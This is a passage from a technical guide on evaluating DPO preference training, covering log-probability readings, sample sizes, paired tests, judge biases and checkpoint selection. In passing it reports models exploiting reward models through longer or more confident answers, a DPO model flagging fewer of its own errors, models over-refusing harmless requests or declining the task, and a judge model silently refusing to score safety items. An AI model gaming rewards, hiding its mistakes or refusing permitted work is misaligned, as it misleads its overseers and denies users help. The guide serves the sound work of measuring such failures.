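The absolute log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are already in the training log and show which of the two changed. They are also safer to compare between runs than rewards, which are scaled by beta. In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPOConfig*, Kathi describes models trained at several values of beta. Chosen rewards were higher at higher beta, but the outputs were no different. Kathi had set TRL's DPO trainer to use the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which doesn't contain beta, so beta changed only the scale of the plotted rewards. The log-probabilities cover only the responses in the preference pairs, however,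 so they can't show where any lost probability went.

Ranking accuracy is most useful when the two responses have similar lengths, because length can otherwise determine the ranking. Even then, it doesn't measure how likely the model is to write either response.

The saved faulty samples provide a reading closer to the model's own behaviour. The team scores them at each checkpoint and subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, then does the same for the saved clean samples. For small changes, the average for the faulty samples minus the average for the clean ones approximates the change in the log-odds of an error, by the same identity that described the first on-policy DPO step. For large changes the average can be badly wrong. If 90% of the faulty samples lose 5 nats and the other 10% gain 2, the average change is −4.3 nats, which suggests that only about 1% of the original error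 probability is left. But the total is

$$0.9\,e^{-5} + 0.1\,e^{2} \approx 0.745$$

so about three quarters of it remains. The saved set also can't include kinds of error that the reference model almost never made.

To estimate the policy's divergence from the reference model, the team scores fresh samples under both models and averages the difference in log-probability. This limits how much the error rate can have changed. Halving it from 40% to 20% requires an average divergence of at least

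$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 0.09 \text{ nats}$$

A reading well below that rules out such an improvement, regardless of the accuracy. A high reading is much weaker evidence of one, because a change in formatting can add many nats without changing any figures.

Accuracy is more informative on pairs built for testing. On minimal-edit pairs, which differ in a single number, a model that relies on style or length scores near 50%. Paraphrased pairs test whether the model has learned more than particular wordings. Both kinds can still contain text that the model wouldn't write. Pairs freshly sampled from the model avoid that problem, but Tang and colleagues found roughly chance accuracy on them even for policies that had improved. Low accuracy on fresh samples can also reflect a loss of diversity. Late in the on-policy DPO run in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*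 (2025), the chosen and rejected samples became almost indistinguishable and accuracy collapsed.

For the last measurement, the team cuts each saved faulty summary just before the invented figure, gives the model the report and the text up to the cut, and records the probability of the correct figure. If the figure has several tokens, the team multiplies their probabilities. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) describes a weakness of whole-response scores for programs that this method avoids. The shared text before the error cancels out, but the DPO loss also lowers the probability of the code after it, most of which is correct. A score for the whole response therefore mixes the error with many correct tokens.

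Taking the same measurement on the training pairs directly tests the third explanation. If the correct figure has become likely after the analyst's openings but not after the model's own, what the model learned from the first hasn't transferred to the second. But the measurement works only for errors that start at an identifiable point. If the report gives no revenue figure, the mistake was to begin a sentence about revenue, and no next token can be correct. Another limitation is that the model may no longer write the saved openings.

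### How many samples are enough

Suppose the error rate is 40%. The difference between two independent sets of $n$ samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{n}}$$

and needs to exceed about 1.96 standard errors to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level.

| Samples in each set | Smallest difference that stands out | True fall that the test would detect four times in five |
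|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 24 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 4,000 | 2 points | 3 points |

The last column helps in choosing a sample size. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, comparing two sets of 200 samples will miss it about half the time. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many samples.

Small prompt sets give especially imprecise estimates when the behavior being counted almost never appears. Menezes and colleagues tested their first generation of models for refusals with 16 prompts. If a model refuses none of 16 requests, its true refusal rate could be as high as 19%, based on the Wilson interval, a standard formula that remains reliable near 0% and 100%. They later expanded the set to 218 prompts.

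An evaluation also needs enough samples to support a finding of no change. Rao and Rachuri pooled 600 images per method and found that none of seven versions of DPO moved the average image score by more than 0.05 standard deviations. If the images are independent, a comparison of that size is precise to about 0.11 standard deviations. That rules out an effect as large as the 0.24 they measured for text answers, but not a slight one.

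#### Comparing the same prompts

The team can do better by giving both models the same reports and counting only the reports on which their results differ. Suppose 80 of 200 summaries contain an invented figure before training and 68 do afterwards, a fall from 40% to 34%. Treated as two independent sets, these results are well within chance (p = 0.21). But suppose the paired results look like this:

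| | Clean after training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Error before training** | 18 | 62 |
| **Clean before training** | 114 | 6 |

Training fixed the error on 18 reports and introduced it on 6. If training had made no difference, each of these 24 changes would have been equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Menezes and colleagues also used.

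Pairing helps because it removes the variation that comes from some reports being harder than others. If half the reports led to an error 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, pairing would lower the smallest detectable difference with 200 prompts from about 10 points to under 8, even with independent random draws. At temperature zero the gain can be much larger, because a result changes only where training changed the text. If every report had the same 40% chance of an error, pairing random draws would not help. The team can check how much pairing random draws would help by sampling the reference model twice on each prompt and counting how often the two results disagree.

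*Latent Molecular Rollout Towards Causal World Models* (2026) shows why the comparison should also include a trivial baseline. One of its tests compares a DPO-trained model with a rule that gives the same answer on all 255 rows. After four passes of training, the model got the direction right on 43 rows that the rule got wrong, and the rule got it right on 54 that the model got wrong (p = 0.31). The researchers chose the rule's answer using those same rows, which favours the rule, and they don't treat this as their main test. Even so, the test did not show that using the input made the model more accurate than a fixed answer.

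Taking several samples per prompt helps if prompts are scarce, but adding new prompts measures the error rate more precisely. With the same mix of hard and easy reports, five samples for each of 200 reports give a margin of error of about 4.8 points, while one sample for each of 1,000 reports gives about 3.

Chance also affects the results through the training run and the choice of checkpoint. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, DPO improved one quality score by an average of 0.089 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so a single run would have been representative. A team can't assume that its own runs will be as consistent. If it tests ten checkpoints that are no better than the reference model, the chance that at least one seems significantly better could be as high as one in five. The untouched prompts are for retesting the chosen checkpoint.

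### Win rates and model judges

A judge can reasonably prefer a clear, well-organised summary with one invented figure to a clumsy summary with none, so the win rate can rise while the model still invents figures.

Judges also make mistakes. If a judge picks the truly better response with probability $a$, whichever model wrote it, a true win rate $w$ appears as

$$w' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

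With $a$ = 0.7, a true win rate of 70% appears as 58%. Such errors hide improvements, but a judge's biases can create false ones. Menezes and colleagues list known biases of model judges, including favouring the first response, longer responses, and the judge's own text. They also cite work by Zhang in which changing the judge's prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points. The team can show the judge each pair in both orders and compare responses of similar length. Correcting scores for length can have side effects, though. Geng and colleagues' model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers, and they suspect that a length correction explains its low AlpacaEval 2.0 score.

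Menezes and colleagues also found that a judge model can drop items without anyone noticing. On two of the six safety items in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, the judge refused to give a score, whatever the response contained. Its provider returned the refusal as a normal result instead of an error, so the average left out those items. The researchers had to correct eight earlier reports. Recording the number of responses scored alongside the average score would make such omissions visible.

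A judge that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate later. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with a fixed reward model, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest samples generally fell during training and was at times close to chance. If no program can detect the error, the team should ask a judge a narrow question, such as whether each figure in the summary appears in the report, and check the judge's answers by hand at several checkpoints.

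### General benchmarks as a check for damage

Benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge or coding can show what training broke, but they rarely test for the target error, so they can't show that training succeeded. Kim and colleagues found only minor changes on GSM8K (maths) and MMLU (general knowledge), and concluded that their improvements did not come from exploiting flaws in the reward model. The results suggest that those skills survived, but they don't rule out such exploitation, because a model could learn to raise its reward score with longer or more confident answers and still solve the same maths problems.

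Which checks are useful depends on what the training might damage. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), DPO made a model's answers more accurate, but the model was less honest about its mistakes in a later check. The original model flagged 67.8% of its own errors, while two DPO-trained versions flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. A similar change in the company reports could mean fewer invented figures but also fewer warnings about doubtful ones. Menezes and colleagues kept a set of 184 items to check whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests had also begun to refuse harmless ones.

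Evaluation should also include reading the model's benchmark answers. Rao and Rachuri report that Janus-Pro answered "no" to every question in POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, before and after DPO. Its accuracy was still between 57% and 66%, because "no" is the correct answer to about 60% of the questions.

### Accuracy and outputs side by side

Two papers from 2026 show how differently researchers judge a DPO stage. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan advertising videos for TikTok. They showed users groups of 12 videos for the same product and made preference pairs from the plans behind the videos with the highest and lowest click rates. They evaluated the DPO stage by preference accuracy on held-out pairs, which rose from 50.18% to 57.41%.

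These two figures measure slightly different things. Implicit rewards are all zero before DPO, so Bu and colleagues scored the starting model by ranking accuracy and the trained model by its implicit rewards. With 10,000 validation pairs, the second figure is certainly above chance, but the increase reflects both a change in the model and a change of measure.

They also tested outputs, though less prominently. They generated videos for the validation prompts with both the DPO model and the starting model, and two reward models compared the results. The DPO model won 54.18% of the comparisons on predicted clicks and 49.48% on a set of quality standards. The click model scored the more successful video higher in only 60.85% of its own validation pairs, so noise may hide part of the gain. In an online test, clicks per view rose 2.72%, but the test covered DPO and a later round of reinforcement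 learning together. The evidence for DPO alone is a modest improvement in predicted clicks and none in quality.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve reasoning problems with Z3, a program that checks logical statements. They evaluated their DPO stage by sampling four attempts at each of 7,254 problems. The table gives the results for their 4-billion-parameter model.

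| Model | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once in four | Problems solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

DPO cut the share of wrong attempts from 4% to 3%. The DPO model solved 25 problems that the fine-tuned model never solved and failed to solve 8 that the fine-tuned model did, a split that would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.005). The fine-tuned model solved 89% of the problems in all four attempts (last column). If every attempt had the same 96% chance of success, it would have solved only 85% that consistently, so its failures must be concentrated on certain problems.

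Ganguly and colleagues also ran a control that most DPO evaluations lack. They gave another copy of the model additional ordinary fine-tuning, using the same amount of computation as DPO. On five difficult benchmarks, this copy solved 44.0% of the problems on all four attempts, compared with 43.9% for the DPO model, though the DPO model had slightly more correct attempts overall (60.3% against 59.1%). Some of the improvement may therefore come from further training of any kind. The main results don't include pair accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether it would have predicted these outcomes.

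A few recent papers do report both kinds of measurement. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* gives the log readings for three of its 16 configurations:

| Configuration | Accuracy | Margin | Chosen reward | Result on the agent's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.93 | 2.83 | +0.03 | better in three of four areas |
| 150 steps | 0.91 | 3.93 | −0.28 | banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
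| 150 steps, higher learning rate, lower beta | 0.94 | 5.05 | −1.16 | lost earlier skills in airline and retail tasks |

The worst configuration had the highest preference accuracy and the largest margin. The best one improved the overall airline score, but the share of airline tasks with missing arguments in a tool call rose from 2% to 6%. The preference pairs and the evaluation came from the same set of tasks, so the improvements may not carry over to new tasks.

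*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) compares DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on clinical questions, using random wrong answers as the rejected responses. Near step 400, the DPO training loss fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5-7B. Every inaccurate pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so at most about 10% and 4% of the pairs measured at that point can have been inaccurate. Yet after training, the share of exactly correct answers was 8 and 14 points lower with DPO than with fine-tuning. The loss had risen again by the end of training, so the link between the low losses and these final results is less direct. With Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model at the start, DPO did 7 points better than fine-tuning.

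### From readings to a likely cause

The table below combines the predictions of the four explanations with some other common failures. No study has tested it as a whole, and several causes can be present at once.

| Pattern of readings | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, an average margin of less than about 1 nat after dividing by beta, and almost no divergence on fresh samples | The shift is too small | Train for longer or raise the learning rate, and keep sampling |
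| High accuracy on ordinary pairs but near 50% on minimal-edit pairs; the style classifier does almost as well as the model | The model has learned a shortcut | Match the style of the two responses, or build pairs by editing one figure |
| The correct figure is much more probable after the openings in the pairs, but not after the model's own | The pairs are unlike the model's text | Build pairs from the model's own samples |
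| Negative chosen reward, saved faulty samples less probable, and new samples with the error in other forms | Probability has moved outside the pairs | Collect fresh pairs, lower the learning rate or change the loss |
| Hardly any clean samples from the reference model, even with many attempts | The model almost never avoids the error | Fine-tune on correct examples before DPO |
| Error rate falls on training prompts only | The model has memorised the reports | Use more varied reports |
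| Error rate falls, but summaries contain fewer figures or the model often declines to answer | The model avoids the task | Match the number of figures within each pair |
| Win rate rises and the error rate stays the same | Summaries have improved in other ways, or the judge is biased | Check the judge by hand and change the pairs |

When the readings match more than one row, the team can repeat the run, changing one thing at a time. The four datasets described earlier distinguish shortcuts from unfamiliar text more reliably than any single reading does.

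### When to stop

Teams often choose a checkpoint by its loss or accuracy on held-out pairs. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks checkpoints by the share of validation pairs with a positive length-normalised margin, and breaks ties by ranking accuracy and then by average margin. If accuracy is above 95% at nearly every checkpoint, as with the company reports, this rule would select a checkpoint based on differences that have little to do with the error.

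Held-out loss is no better at identifying the best checkpoint. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that win rates were higher at checkpoints with a higher evaluation loss, so stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a worse model. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* reports a similar mismatch in ordinary fine-tuning. The loss was lowest near step 600 for three versions of the data, but for two of them the step-600 model did worse on the agent's tasks than the final model, from step 1,396.

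*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* also argues that early stopping isn't an option because nobody can monitor the win rate during training, but that claim is too strong. Frequent comparisons by a judge can be expensive, but Singhal and colleagues scored samples on held-out prompts throughout training, and a program can check 400 summaries for invented figures at very little cost.

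The company reports team could therefore adopt the following rule before it begins, with its own numbers for the limits:

1. Accept a checkpoint only if its error rate on the held-out prompts is at least 10 points below the reference model's and the paired test rules out chance.
2. Reject it if the summaries contain noticeably fewer figures, or if any check for damage has fallen by more than an agreed amount.
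3. Stop the run when the error rate has not improved for three checkpoints in a row, even if the margins are still growing. In the first hundred steps, while the margins are tiny, let it continue.
4. Test the best accepted checkpoint once on the untouched prompts, and call training finished only if the fall in the error rate holds up there.

If no checkpoint passes, the run has failed, even if its preference accuracy is 100%. The team then goes back to the table of causes and changes the pairs, the loss or the size of the shift before training again.
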